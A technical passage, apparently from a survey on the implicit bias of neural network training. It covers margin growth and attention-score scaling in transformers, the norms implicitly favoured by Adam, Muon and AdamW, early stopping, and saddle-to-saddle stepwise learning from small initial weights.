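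But this growth is much too fast for margin maximisation. Between $10^4$ and $10^5$ steps, $\sqrt t$ rises by a factor of 3.2 and $\sqrt{\log t}$ by a factor of 1.12. A random walk in many dimensions would behave much the same as T5. Its distance from the origin grows like $\sqrt t$ and successive positions become nearly parallel, yet its direction never converges, because the position after $2t$ steps is always about 45° from the position after $t$. The direction of the updates is also evidence against margin maximisation. Ji and Telgarsky proved that in homogeneous networks the gradient flow updates become parallel to the weights, but in T5 the cosine between update and weights rose to about 0.15 early on and then fell to nearly 0.

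Merrill and colleagues also tested how close trained models are to the limit of infinite weights, in which attention goes only to the tokens with the highest score. They multiplied all the weights by 1,000 and compared the internal representations before and after. In the final layers of T5 and XLNet, another language model, the cosine similarity was at least 0.9. In two small models trained on newspaper text, most heads attended either to about one position or evenly to all positions. So trained transformers resembled their infinite-weight versions, even though margin growth probably did not enlarge their weights.

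In recent large runs, many norms stop growing or shrink, mainly because of weight decay. In *OPEN-1B*, the query and key norms stopped growing after 120 to 180 billion tokens, while the value norms grew more and more slowly until the end. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that weights in the Pythia family of language models were largest after 20,000 to 50,000 steps and then shrank. In a run described in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), the query, key and value norms rose as the learning rate warmed up and fell as the learning rate decayed.

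### A faster law for attention scores

Attention scores are a better place to look for drift, and some of them grow faster than any logarithm. Liu and colleagues explain this with a short argument. Let $\beta$ be the typical size of the scores, and let $\Delta$ be the gap between the highest and the second-highest score, divided by $\beta$. If the target distribution is much sharper than the model's, the loss on an example falls exponentially with $\beta\Delta$. Only examples with gaps below about $1/\beta$ still contribute much. If the data contain gaps arbitrarily close to zero, the share of such examples is proportional to $1/\beta$, and so is the loss. Its slope is then proportional to $1/\beta^2$, and gradient flow gives

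$$\frac{d\beta}{d\tau}\propto\frac1{\beta^{2}},\qquad \beta\propto\tau^{1/3},\qquad \mathcal L-\mathcal L_{\min}\propto\tau^{-1/3},$$

where $\tau$ is the sum of the step sizes so far. Doubling the scores takes eight times as long. Under logarithmic growth, by contrast, doubling a gap squares the time, so $10^4$ steps become $10^8$ instead of 80,000.

The two laws differ because margin theory assumes a fixed, finite training set, which has a smallest gap. Once $\beta$ is much larger than the inverse of that gap, the loss falls exponentially and growth becomes logarithmic. With $n$ examples, the smallest gap is of order $1/n$. If only the scale of the weights changes, the logarithmic phase begins at a $\tau$ of order $n^3$. Ignoring constants, this is $10^9$ for a thousand examples and about $10^{35}$ for 400 billion tokens. A single pass over fresh text has no fixed smallest gap. On this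 account, training of large language models stops long before the logarithmic phase that the margin theorems describe.

Liu and colleagues found the predicted pattern in Pythia and OLMo-2, two model families with public checkpoints. After they subtracted an estimated floor, the loss fell with exponents close to ⅓. The scores of many sharply focused attention heads grew at about the predicted rate, while those of the output layer levelled off. They also trained a small Pythia model with squared error on the output scores, which bypasses the final softmax. The scores of some attention heads kept growing at about the same rate after those of the output layer had stopped, so the final softmax cannot be the only cause.

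The exact exponent is less certain than the growth. Liu and colleagues compared the attention scores with a reference line by eye, and the exponent of the loss depends on the floor they subtract. *OPEN-1B* reports that no floor could be identified in its own run, and fits an exponent of 0.05 without one. A loss that follows the law also doesn't prove that scores are growing. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same decline in loss in a one-layer model with weight decay, where the scores hardly grew because the weights kept changing direction.

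Attention starts to sharpen early in training. *$S^3$* (2026) reports that in Pythia-1.4B, the entire fall in attention entropy took place within about the first 2% of training steps. This can be consistent with scores that grow until the end, because overall entropy is a poor measure of change in the sharpest heads. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 1,024 tokens has an entropy of 6.9, while a sharp head is already near 0, so sharpening it further barely changes the average.

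The hopeful reading is therefore right that attention sharpens. Its claim about which solution the weights approach during training has much less support, because none of these measurements compares the weights with the solution of a margin problem.

### Stopping before the limit

The limit may also be a worse classifier than models reached earlier in training. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies a linear classifier with Gaussian inputs and random labels whose log-odds are linear in the input. There are at least as many dimensions as examples, so the training data are separable even though the labels are noisy. As usual, gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction.

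If training stops at a well-chosen time, the model's predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the number of examples grows. If training never stops, the model's growing overconfidence makes its loss on new data grow to infinity, and its probabilities remain wrong by at least a fixed amount.

Shrinking the weights afterwards would fix the overconfidence but leave the direction unchanged, and the direction can be poor too. For one class of problems, Wu and colleagues prove that any classifier that fits all $n$ noisy training labels has an error rate that exceeds the best possible by at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{\log n}$. Halving this bound requires raising $n$ to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 examples to $10^{12}$. With early stopping, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially as the target excess error shrinks. The stopping time in the proof depends on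 the true classifier, so a practitioner would have to choose it using held-out data instead.

The implicit bias remains when training stops early. For any smooth convex loss, Wu and colleagues compare the weights after $t$ steps of gradient descent from zero, with step size $\eta$, to the weights that minimise the loss plus the penalty $\lVert w\rVert^2/(2\eta t)$. The two weight vectors are never more than 45° apart, and their lengths differ by a factor of at most 3.4. Gradient descent therefore favours small weights from the first step, although 45° is a loose guarantee and the proof does not extend to transformers.

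Language has the same kind of noise as these labels. If a context occurs only once in the training data, the token that followed it has an observed frequency of 1, however many other tokens could have followed. A model that reached Thrampoulidis's limit on such data would predict that one token with certainty. Training ends long before then, which is an advantage for a language model that should give realistic probabilities.

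## How Adam and Muon change the margin

Almost all the results so far concern gradient descent. Practitioners usually train transformers with Adam, which rescales the step of each weight separately, or more recently with Muon, which rescales the step of each weight matrix as a whole. On a homogeneous network, both can still increase a margin, but the margin depends on a different measure of weight size for each optimiser, so they can reach different classifiers.

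### Steepest descent in a norm

Which step of length 1 lowers the loss fastest? The answer depends on how one measures length. For a gradient $g$, *steepest descent* in a norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ moves in the direction

$$u=\arg\min_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\langle u,g\rangle.$$

In the Euclidean norm, the best step of norm 1 is the usual downhill direction, $-g/\lVert g\rVert_2$, where $g$ is the gradient. The *maximum-coordinate norm* $\lVert u\rVert_\infty$ is the largest $|u_j|$, so a step of norm 1 can move every coordinate by 1, and the best step is $-\mathrm{sign}(g)$, which gives sign descent. For a matrix, the *spectral norm* is the largest singular value. If the gradient has the singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, the best step is $-UV^{\top}$, whose nonzero singular values are all 1.

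Lyu and Li's proof of margin growth adapts to any of these norms. Let $s$ be the distance travelled, measured in the chosen norm. Per unit of distance, the loss falls by $\lVert g\rVert_*=-\langle u,g\rangle$, which also bounds $-\langle\theta,g\rangle$ by $\lVert\theta\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert_*$. Euler's identity gives $-\langle\theta,g\rangle\ge M\mathcal L\log\frac1{\mathcal L}$, as before, so

$$\frac{d}{ds}\log\log\frac1{\mathcal L}=\frac{\lVert g\rVert_*}{\mathcal L\log(1/\mathcal L)}\ge\frac{M}{\lVert\theta\rVert}\ge M\,\frac{d\log\lVert\theta\rVert}{ds}.$$

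The last inequality holds because moving $\theta$ by one unit increases its norm by at most one unit. The smoothed margin $\log(1/\mathcal L)/\lVert\theta\rVert^M$, defined with the same norm that measures the steps, therefore never falls. Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Flavors of Margin* for homogeneous networks under infinitely small steps, and show that every limiting direction is a KKT point of the margin problem in that norm.

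Two data points are enough to show that the maximum-margin direction depends on the norm. Let $(2,1)$ have label +1 and $(-2,-1)$ label −1. For a linear classifier, both points give the constraint $2w_1+w_2\ge1$. The solution with the smallest Euclidean norm is $(0.4,\,0.2)$, and the one with the smallest maximum absolute coordinate is $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$. In the Euclidean norm, the margin is 2.24 for the direction $(2,1)$ and 2.12 for $(1,1)$. In the maximum-coordinate norm, the margins are 2.5 and 3, respectively. Starting from zero, gradient descent follows $(2,1)$ and sign descent follows $(1,1)$. The resulting classifiers label some new points differently. For example, gradient descent's classifier labels $(1,-1.5)$ as +1, and sign descent's labels it as −1.

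### Adam, Muon and mixtures of the two

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and changes the weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the *stability constant* $\epsilon$ ($10^{-8}$ by default in PyTorch) prevents division by zero. If the gradient changes slowly and $\epsilon$ is negligible, $m$ is close to $g$ and $\sqrt v$ is close to $|g|$, so Adam resembles sign descent. Muon computes the spectral step $-UV^{\top}$ from a running average of each matrix's gradient.

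Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove that the limiting direction is again a KKT point, in these norms:

| Optimiser | Norm in the margin problem |
|---|---|
| Adam with $\epsilon=0$ | largest absolute value of any weight |
| Muon | largest spectral norm of any weight matrix |
| Muon for matrices, Adam for the other weights | the larger of $\frac{\eta_A}{\eta_M}$ times the largest spectral norm, and the largest absolute value among the other weights |

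Muon works only on matrices, so in practice it is often combined with Adam, which trains the other parameters. The norm for this combination depends on both learning rates, $\eta_A$ for Adam and $\eta_M$ for Muon. Raising $\eta_M$ lets the matrices grow larger for the same value of the norm.

The theorem assumes:

1. The network is homogeneous of degree $M$ and continuously differentiable in its weights. Squared ReLU qualifies, but ReLU needs a further assumption about how its gradients settle.
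2. The loss has an exponential tail, and training uses the whole dataset at every step, with infinitely small steps.
3. The learning rate falls faster than $t^{1/M-1}$, though its sum still diverges. For $M=2$ this means faster than $t^{-1/2}$.
4. The direction of the weights converges, and the limit has a positive margin.
5. For Adam, the learning rate never rises, $v$ averages over at least as long a period as $m$, and no weight starts with a zero gradient.

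A transformer's softmax, residual connections and normalisation break the first assumption, homogeneity. Ordinary training also breaks the second, full-batch gradients, because it uses mini-batches. It often breaks the third as well, because a constant learning rate never satisfies it. The fourth, directional convergence, is plausible but unproved for Adam and Muon. Ji and Telgarsky's proof covers gradient flow but not these optimisers.

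To test the theorem, Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks to tell even from odd digits in 2,048 MNIST images, with a learning rate proportional to $t^{-0.8}$ and $\epsilon=10^{-20}$. Training stopped at a loss of $10^{-8}$. Averaged over ten random seeds, normalised gradient descent had the largest Euclidean margin and Muon the largest spectral margin. Signum (sign descent with momentum) had the largest margin in the maximum-coordinate norm, followed by Adam. Throughout the second half of training, the cosine between the current and the final weights was above 0.99, which supports directional convergence but allows an angle of up to 8°. ReLU networks behaved similarly, although they appeared to violate the extra assumption. Each optimiser also led in its own norm on a four-layer network trained on 4,096 CIFAR-10 images of cats and aeroplanes.

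### Slower learning-rate decay

The third assumption matters a great deal. *Watch Your Step*, a later paper by Gronich and Vardi (2026), shows that Adam with $\epsilon=0$ loses its maximum-coordinate bias if the learning rate falls more slowly than $t^{1/M-1/2}$. For $M>2$, this includes a constant learning rate.

The cause is the memory in $v$. Each step multiplies the contribution of old gradients to $v$ by a fixed factor $\beta_2$, typically 0.999. If the squared gradients shrink faster than that, the early ones dominate $v$ for good. From then on, $v$ shrinks by the same factor for every weight, and the ratios between weights stay frozen. Adam then acts like gradient descent with a separate fixed learning rate for each weight, and it approaches a KKT point of

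$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\sum_j\sqrt{\omega_j}\,\theta_j^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_if(\theta;x_i)\ge1\ \text{for every } i,$$

where $\omega_j$ is the limit of $v_j/\beta_2^{\,t}$. The early gradients help to set $\omega_j$, so the norm differs from run to run. For deep linear networks, Gronich and Vardi prove that no fixed norm can describe all the runs.

Between the two thresholds, the proof of a maximum-coordinate bias assumes that the gradient's direction converges and that no coordinate of the limit is zero. The experiments used three-layer ReLU networks on 1,024 MNIST images, for which the thresholds are $t^{-0.67}$ and $t^{-0.17}$. The maximum-coordinate margin was largest for a learning rate proportional to $t^{-0.7}$, smaller for $t^{-0.5}$ and $t^{-0.3}$, and smallest for $t^{-0.1}$ and a constant rate.

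Adam also reduces the loss much faster than gradient descent at this stage. With a constant learning rate and $M>2$, the logarithm of the loss falls by about $\tfrac12\log(1/\beta_2)$ per step, or 0.0005 for $\beta_2=0.999$. The unnormalised margin therefore grows by about 50 in 100,000 steps, whereas under gradient descent it grows only in proportion to $\log t$. But when the loss is this small, the gradients are so small that $\epsilon$ is no longer negligible.

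### The dispute over the stability constant

Proofs from 2021 and 2022 that kept $\epsilon$ positive showed that Adam maximises the Euclidean margin. As the loss goes to zero, $\sqrt v$ falls below any fixed $\epsilon$, and the step becomes $-\eta\,m/\epsilon$, which is gradient descent with momentum. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) sets $\epsilon$ to zero and finds the maximum-coordinate margin for linear classifiers. The argument is that $\epsilon$ is negligible for most of a real run. Experiments with $\epsilon=10^{-8}$ showed the same bias.

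Both claims are right, but for different stages of training. We can see this in the two-point example if we drop the running averages, so that each coordinate moves by $-\eta\,g_j/(|g_j|+\epsilon)$. With the average exponential loss, a learning rate of 0.001 and $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, the loss reaches $\epsilon$ after about 6,400 steps. The ratio $w_2/w_1$ is then 0.98, close to the value of 1 for the maximum-coordinate solution. The steps soon become proportional to the gradient, but the ratio takes about 1.3 billion steps to reach 0.75, halfway to the Euclidean value of 0.5, because the weight vector is already long and now grows only logarithmically.

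In *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, Fan and Szepesvári (2026) prove that Adam's steps become gradient-like long before its classifier approaches the best Euclidean margin, when the learning rate falls like $t^{-a}$ and Adam's stability constant $\epsilon$ is small. For $a=\tfrac12$, the steps become gradient-like after order $(\log\frac1\epsilon)^2$ steps, but coming within a fixed distance of the best Euclidean margin takes a number of steps that grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$, provided that no classifier maximises both the Euclidean and $\ell_\infty$ margins. For $a=1$, the number of steps needed to come that close to the best Euclidean margin is exponential in a power of $1/\epsilon$. In experiments on eight synthetic datasets with $\epsilon=10^{-11}$, Adam's steps came to within about 6% of a scaled gradient while 83% of the gap in Euclidean margin remained.

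The maximum-coordinate result therefore better describes a linear classifier trained for a realistic time. In the MNIST experiments of *Watch Your Step*, runs with $\epsilon=10^{-8}$ also had similar margins to runs with $\epsilon=0$ through most of training. Later, under the faster-decaying learning rates, the Euclidean margin rose while the maximum-coordinate margin fell.

Shrinking the constant $\epsilon$ during training can select solutions between the Euclidean and maximum-coordinate ones. In *Stability Annealing Selects the Implicit Bias of Smoothed Sign Descent*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) let $\epsilon$ fall like $e^{-\kappa S}$, where $S$ is the sum of the step sizes so far. In the two-point example, $\kappa$ can take any value between 0 and 3, where 3 is the largest maximum-coordinate margin. The result is the Euclidean solution when $\kappa$ is near 0 and the maximum-coordinate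 solution when it is near 3. At $\kappa=2$, the ratio $w_2/w_1$ settles at 0.78. The theorem covers the update rule without running averages, and their tests did not support extending it to Adam.

Adam's implicit bias can also depend on batch size. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam with one example per step converges to the Euclidean solution, even without $\epsilon$. Signum keeps the maximum-coordinate bias at any batch size.

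### Attention under other optimisers

In the attention SVM, the constraints separate each selected token from the others, and the optimiser determines which norm of the key-query matrix $W$ is minimised under those constraints. Julistiono, Tarzanagh and Azizan (2024), in *Optimizing Attention with Mirror Descent*, identify this norm for a family of mirror descent algorithms indexed by a number $p>1$. *Mirror descent* transforms each weight, subtracts the gradient from the transformed value, and then reverses the transformation. Here the transformation raises the weight's absolute value to the power $p-1$ and keeps its sign, so $p=2$ is ordinary gradient descent.

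With a fixed output vector, $W$ converges in direction to the matrix that satisfies the same constraints with the smallest $\big(\sum_{ij}|W_{ij}|^p\big)^{1/p}$. Like the local theorem for gradient descent, this result requires training to start with large weights close to that direction. For the single constraint $2w_1+w_2\ge1$, the solution has $w_2/w_1=2^{-1/(p-1)}$, which is 0.71 for $p=3$, 0.5 for $p=2$ and 0.001 for $p=1.1$. A small $p$ favours sparse matrices, and as $p$ grows the solution approaches the one with the smallest maximum absolute entry. In each of 100 synthetic problems, training with $p=1.75$, 2 and 3 approached the solution for that $p$.

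Julistiono and colleagues also trained transformers to classify film reviews, with equal numbers of layers and heads per layer:

| Algorithm | 3 layers | 4 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p=1.1$ | 83.47% | 83.36% | 83.65% |
| $p=2$ (gradient descent) | 81.66% | 81.05% | 82.22% |
| $p=3$ | 82.57% | 82.40% | 81.97% |

The key matrices had 18,206 entries of absolute value 0.06 or more with $p=1.1$, compared with 27,224 with gradient descent. Sparsity alone probably doesn't explain the better accuracy, since $p=3$ also beat gradient descent at two of the three sizes. The advantage disappeared for vision transformers on CIFAR-10, where Adam and all the values of $p$ reached about 82% accuracy. The weights also probably didn't come near their limit. For $p=1.1$, the proved bound on their distance from it shrinks like $(\log t)^{-0.1}$, which is still 0.77 after a million steps.

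In *Theoretical Analysis of Muon on Transformers for Next-Token Prediction*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) train the output of a one-layer model on single-token contexts, then freeze it and train $W$. With Muon and step sizes that fall like $t^{-1/2}$, the margin between tokens, divided by the spectral norm of $W$, comes within order $\log t/\sqrt t$ of its maximum. With the same step sizes, Adam with a fixed $\epsilon$ instead approaches the maximum margin relative to the Frobenius norm, with a gap of order $1/\log t$. The proof assumes orthonormal embeddings, a $W$ that separates all the correct tokens, and contexts in which no token is more frequent than the correct one.

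After 20,000 steps in simulations with 64 tokens and 1,024 contexts, Muon was closer than Adam to the best spectral margin, and Adam was closer to the best Frobenius margin. The comparison did not include the maximum-coordinate margin, so it does not show how far Adam had moved between the maximum-coordinate and Frobenius biases.

The spectral norm charges only for the largest singular value, so the others can grow up to that size for free. For the two sequences that earlier separated the Frobenius and nuclear norms, the spectral solution is

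$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac13\\[2pt]\tfrac13&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both of its singular values are 1.05, whereas the nuclear-norm solution had rank 1. Splitting $W$ into key and query matrices does not necessarily restore the preference for low rank. If $d_k$ is large enough, the smallest possible value of $\max(\lVert W_Q\rVert,\lVert W_K\rVert)^2$ in the spectral norm equals the spectral norm of $W$. This suggests that the low-rank bias of separate keys and queries comes from gradient descent rather than from attention, although the calculation concerns only the smallest weights that produce a given $W$, not the path of training. Muon's equal treatment of directions also affects how it learns features step by step from small weights.

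### AdamW turns growth into a bound

Most transformers trained with Adam use AdamW, which adds weight decay of strength $\lambda$. On average, Adam can move a weight $\theta_j$ away from zero by at most about $\eta$ per step, and the decay pulls it back by $\eta\lambda|\theta_j|$. The two balance at $|\theta_j|=1/\lambda$, so the weights can no longer grow without bound.

Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove that if full-batch AdamW converges, its limit is a KKT point of

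$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal L(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_j|\theta_j|\le\frac1\lambda.$$

They omit $\epsilon$ and assume that the learning rate never rises, that its sum diverges, and that $v$ averages over at least as long a period as $m$. The idea is easiest to see for sign descent, where a step with weight decay is

$$\theta\;\to\;(1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta+\eta\lambda\cdot\Big(-\frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)}{\lambda}\Big).$$

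Each step moves the weights a small part of the way towards the corner of the allowed box where a linear approximation of the loss is lowest. This is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a classical method for constrained problems.

The theorem requires a continuously differentiable loss but not homogeneity, so it allows softmax, residual connections and normalisation. However, its conclusion is about the loss, not the margin. For a homogeneous network with $n$ examples and the exponential loss, the weights that minimise the loss within the box have a normalised maximum-coordinate margin within $\lambda^M\log n$ of the largest possible. If the loss has a minimum inside the box, as it can when the same context is followed by different next tokens, the constraint may have no effect.

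Weight decay also determines how much the stability constant matters. In the two-point example with $\lambda=0.1$, AdamW without $\epsilon$ ends at $(10,10)$, where the gradient is of order $10^{-13}$. With $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, it stops at about $(6.7,\,5.0)$, where the ratio of the second coordinate to the first is 0.75, midway between the ratios for the two margin solutions. With $\lambda=1$, it stops near $(1,1)$, where the gradient is still millions of times larger than $\epsilon$, so it still reaches the maximum-coordinate solution.

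## Learning in steps from small initial weights

The features a network has by the time it fits its training data depend on the path its weights took during training. A simple network with very small initial weights learns in the steps described earlier, a pattern known as *saddle-to-saddle dynamics*. On each plateau of the loss, the weights are near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some directions.

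### Why small weights cause plateaus

Take a model with two outputs, $a_1b_1$ and $a_2b_2$, whose targets are $s_1=2$ and $s_2=1$, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. The gradient for $a_j$ is proportional to $b_j$ and vice versa, so if all four weights are zero, none of them moves. If they start at 0.001 instead, each product $u_j=a_jb_j$ follows

$$\frac{du_j}{dt}=2u_j(s_j-u_j).$$

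While the product $u_j$ is small, it grows like $e^{2s_jt}$, so the product with the larger target $s_j$ grows faster. Under gradient flow, the first product rises from 10% to 90% of its target between times 3.1 and 4.2, and the second between 5.8 and 8.0. The loss starts at 2.5 and stays near 0.5 between the two rises. If the weights start at 0.5, the products reach half their targets at nearly the same time (0.49 and 0.55), and there is no plateau.

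*Alternating Gradient Flows* extends this picture to two-layer networks with squared loss. It divides the hidden neurons into active ones, which shape the output, and dormant ones, whose weights are still tiny. On a plateau, the active neurons have done all they can and leave a residual $r(x)$, the part of the target they miss. Each dormant neuron, with weights $\theta_i$ and output $f_i$, climbs its *utility*

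$$\mathcal U_i(\theta_i)=\mathbb E_x\,\langle f_i(x;\theta_i),\,r(x)\rangle,$$

which measures how well its output matches the residual. A dormant neuron has to grow by a large factor before it affects the output, and while it grows it turns towards a direction of high utility. The first one whose norm reaches about 1 becomes active. The active neurons then lower the loss together until they reach the next plateau, and the dormant ones continue from where they were, with a new residual.

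The time a neuron takes to become active depends on the degree of the utility in its weights. Suppose the neuron already points in its best direction, where weights of norm 1 have utility $U$. Starting from a norm of 0.001, it takes about $3.5/U$ if the degree is 2 and about $333/U$ if the degree is 3.

The paper's main nonlinear example is addition modulo 20. A template of 20 numbers represents zero, and the same template shifted cyclically by $a$ places represents $a$. The network receives the templates for $a$ and $b$ and has to output the one for $a+b$. The template is a sum of three cosine waves with Fourier amplitudes 10, 5 and 2.5, and the hidden neurons square their input, so the utility has degree 3. A neuron's utility is highest when all its weights oscillate at the template's strongest frequency, and this maximum is proportional to the cube of that frequency's amplitude. The network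 therefore learns the strongest wave first. The residual then contains only the other two, and the process repeats.

A dormant neuron of norm $\rho$ takes at least about $0.11/\rho$ to become active for the first wave, $0.88/\rho$ for the second and $7.0/\rho$ for the third. The predicted loss falls from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31 and finally to 0. A network with 18 hidden neurons learned the waves in this order, and its training closely followed the prediction. Squaring also produces unwanted waves, which neurons with the same frequency but different phases can cancel, so each wave needs several neurons, and six are enough.

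The calculation assumes that all the neurons for one wave become active together. The paper's proof that its procedure matches gradient flow in the limit of tiny initial weights covers only diagonal linear networks, which resemble the two-output model above. Fourier features can also maximise the margin on modular addition, but margins do not explain the order of learning here because the loss is squared error.

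### Saddles from narrower networks

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain why each plateau corresponds to a simpler model. Their explanation covers networks built from interchangeable units, which can be neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads. When a narrow network is at a stationary point, we can widen it by copying an existing unit and splitting that unit's output weight between the two copies. The network's output does not change and the gradient remains zero, so every stationary point of the narrow network is also one of the wider network. It is usually a saddle of the wider network if the extra unit can reduce the loss.

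Zhang and colleagues also find paths between these saddles. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical, and the wide network continues to behave like a narrower one. For ReLU units, proportional weights are enough. The network moves from one saddle to the next through weight configurations of this kind, with one more effective unit than before.

These constructions work at any depth, but they do not prove that training follows these routes. Zhang and colleagues study that question in two-layer models with squared loss, where small initial weights make learning proceed in steps for two different reasons.

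In a linear network, the steps come from the data, because every neuron grows fastest along the strongest singular direction of the correlation between inputs and targets. By the time the weights in that direction have grown from $\epsilon$ to about 1, the weights in a direction with half the singular value have reached only about $\sqrt\epsilon$, or 0.03 for $\epsilon=0.001$. All neurons learn the same direction first, so each step adds one to the rank of the network's map.

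In linear attention, the steps come from differences between the heads' initial weights. The task is in-context linear regression. Each sequence contains pairs $(x_n,y_n)$ with $y_n=w\cdot x_n$, where $w$ is new for every sequence, and the model predicts $y$ for one more $x$. Near zero, the size $v$ of a head's weights grows roughly as $dv/dt=v^2$. Under this equation, if two heads start at 0.002 and 0.001, the first reaches 1 at time 499, when the second has only doubled. So one head grows large while the others stay near zero.

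*Alternating Gradient Flows* gives the order and size of the steps in this task when each head's key and query matrices have rank 1. Each new head learns whichever principal component of the inputs has the highest variance among those no active head has learned. The minimum wait before it does so is inversely proportional to the square of that variance. With 30 example pairs per sequence and two components with variances 2 and 1, the loss falls from 1.5 to 0.58 and then to 0.14.

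The two mechanisms lead to different training behaviour, as Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations. Adding heads shortens the plateaus in linear attention because the largest initial values lie closer together, whereas adding neurons to a linear network has little effect. When all singular values are equal, a linear network learns everything in a single drop in the loss after its first plateau, but linear attention still has several plateaus.

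Learning in steps does not require tiny initial weights. If a linear network starts with large low-rank weights plus a small perturbation, its loss drops immediately and reaches plateaus later.

Some models don't learn in steps. A two-layer tanh network with small initial weights at first behaves much like a linear one, and its neurons align in one direction. But tanh is not homogeneous, so neurons with proportional weights do not stay proportional, and nothing guides training to the next saddle. Linear attention with a merged key-query matrix also learns without steps, because a single head can represent the whole solution.

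Softmax attention fits this account less well than linear attention. Setting a softmax head's keys and queries to zero does not switch it off, because the head still averages its tokens. Copying heads is the only construction in the theory that applies to softmax attention. The saddles that training visited in the experiments came from other constructions, which require units that can be switched off or whose output is homogeneous in their weights.

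### One unit of rank at a time

Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, prove a theorem about stepwise learning that does allow softmax. Their transformer can have any number of layers and heads, with residual connections and smooth feed-forward parts, but the key, query, value and output matrices of every head must be diagonal, and training changes only these matrices. The output then depends on the entries of these matrices only through products $u_iv_i$, as in the example with two targets, where each $u_i$ is a key or value weight and $v_i$ is the matching query or output weight.

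Write $g_i$ for minus the derivative of the loss with respect to the product $u_iv_i$. Under gradient flow,

$$\frac{d}{dt}(u_i+v_i)=g_i\,(u_i+v_i),\qquad \frac{d}{dt}(u_i^2-v_i^2)=0.$$

On a plateau the $g_i$ hardly change, so every sum $u_i+v_i$ grows or shrinks exponentially. If the initial weights are of size $\alpha$, the product for the coordinate with the largest $|g_i|$ becomes noticeable first, after a time of about $\log(1/\alpha)/|g_i|$. Reducing $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the length of the plateau but leaves the duration of the drop about the same.

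In each stage, at most one head in the whole transformer gains at most one unit of rank, either in its key-query matrix or in the product of its value and output matrices. The proof also implies that each head's first unit of rank must go to this product. While the product is zero, changing where the head attends does not affect the output, so its key-query weights have zero gradient.

The theorem assumes that no two coordinates become active at the same moment, that every plateau is a strict local minimum for the weights already active, and that small disturbances do not change where the weights settle after a drop in the loss. Boix-Adserà and colleagues checked these assumptions on a single attention head. The second assumption excludes the setting of the margin theorems, where the active weights grow without bound and never reach a minimum.

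### Values first, keys and queries later

In *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, Chen and Luo (2025) drop the diagonal matrices and follow one softmax head with a feed-forward network. Their model has no residual connections or normalisation, and its output for a sequence $X$ of $T$ tokens is

$$f(X)=\tanh(hW_1)\,w_2,\qquad h=\sum_{j=1}^{T}S_{Tj}\,x_jW_V,$$

where $S_{Tj}$ is the attention of the last token to token $j$. The labels are ±1 and the loss is exponential. All weights start as random numbers of size $\epsilon$.

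To see which weights move first, write $W_V=\epsilon\bar W_V$, and likewise for the others, so that the barred matrices have entries of ordinary size. The attention scores contain a query and a key matrix, so they are of order $\epsilon^2$, and every attention weight is $1/T$ plus a correction of order $\epsilon^2$. For small inputs, tanh is nearly the identity. With $\bar x_i$ for the average token of sequence $i$, the loss is

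$$\mathcal L=1-\frac{\epsilon^3}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,\bar x_i\,\bar W_V\bar W_1\bar w_2+O(\epsilon^5).$$

Keys and queries first appear in the terms of order $\epsilon^5$, so their gradient is of order $\epsilon^4$, compared with $\epsilon^2$ for the value and feed-forward weights. At $\epsilon=0.01$, the keys and queries move about 10,000 times more slowly.

In the first stage, training thus increases the single number

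$$E=\nu\,\bar W_V\bar W_1\bar w_2,$$

where $\nu$ is the direction of $\sum_iy_i\bar x_i$, which points from the average token of one class towards that of the other. In suitably rescaled time, $E$ grows at a rate of at least $3E^{4/3}$ once it is positive, so from an initial value of 0.001 it would become infinite by time 10. Chen and Luo prove that this happens for almost every random start. The real weights remain finite, because the approximation fails once they are no longer small, but the calculation shows that they do escape from the region around zero. In ordinary time, the escape takes a time proportional to $1/\epsilon$.

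If the sum is zero, $\nu$ is undefined and the leading term vanishes. On the even-pairs task, strings of two or more letters contribute nothing to this sum, which helps explain why attention had to learn to compare letters before the output layer could separate the strings.

During the escape, the columns of $W_V$ all turn towards the line through $\nu$. Chen and Luo call this *condensation*, and it leaves the matrix nearly rank 1. Their proof also requires every hidden unit to contribute positively to $E$, and certain weight vectors of any two units to have a positive inner product. Once met, these conditions continue to hold, but there is no proof that training reaches them. In a synthetic language task, the share of units and pairs that met them approached 100% within 200 steps.

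The second stage begins when the value and feed-forward weights have nearly stopped changing and the keys and queries are still small. To leading order, the latter then follow linear equations,

$$\frac{dW_Q}{dt}=FW_K,\qquad \frac{dW_K}{dt}=F^{\top}W_Q,$$

with a fixed matrix

$$F\;\propto\;\sum_i y_i\,\ell_i\;x_{iT}^{\top}\sum_{j}(x_{ij}\beta)\,(x_{ij}-\bar x_i),\qquad \beta=W_VW_1w_2.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss of example $i$ under uniform attention, and $x_{ij}\beta$ is what token $j$ adds to the output. The matrix $F$ shifts the last token's attention towards tokens with above-average token scores, as in the earlier model in which values and scores were trained together.

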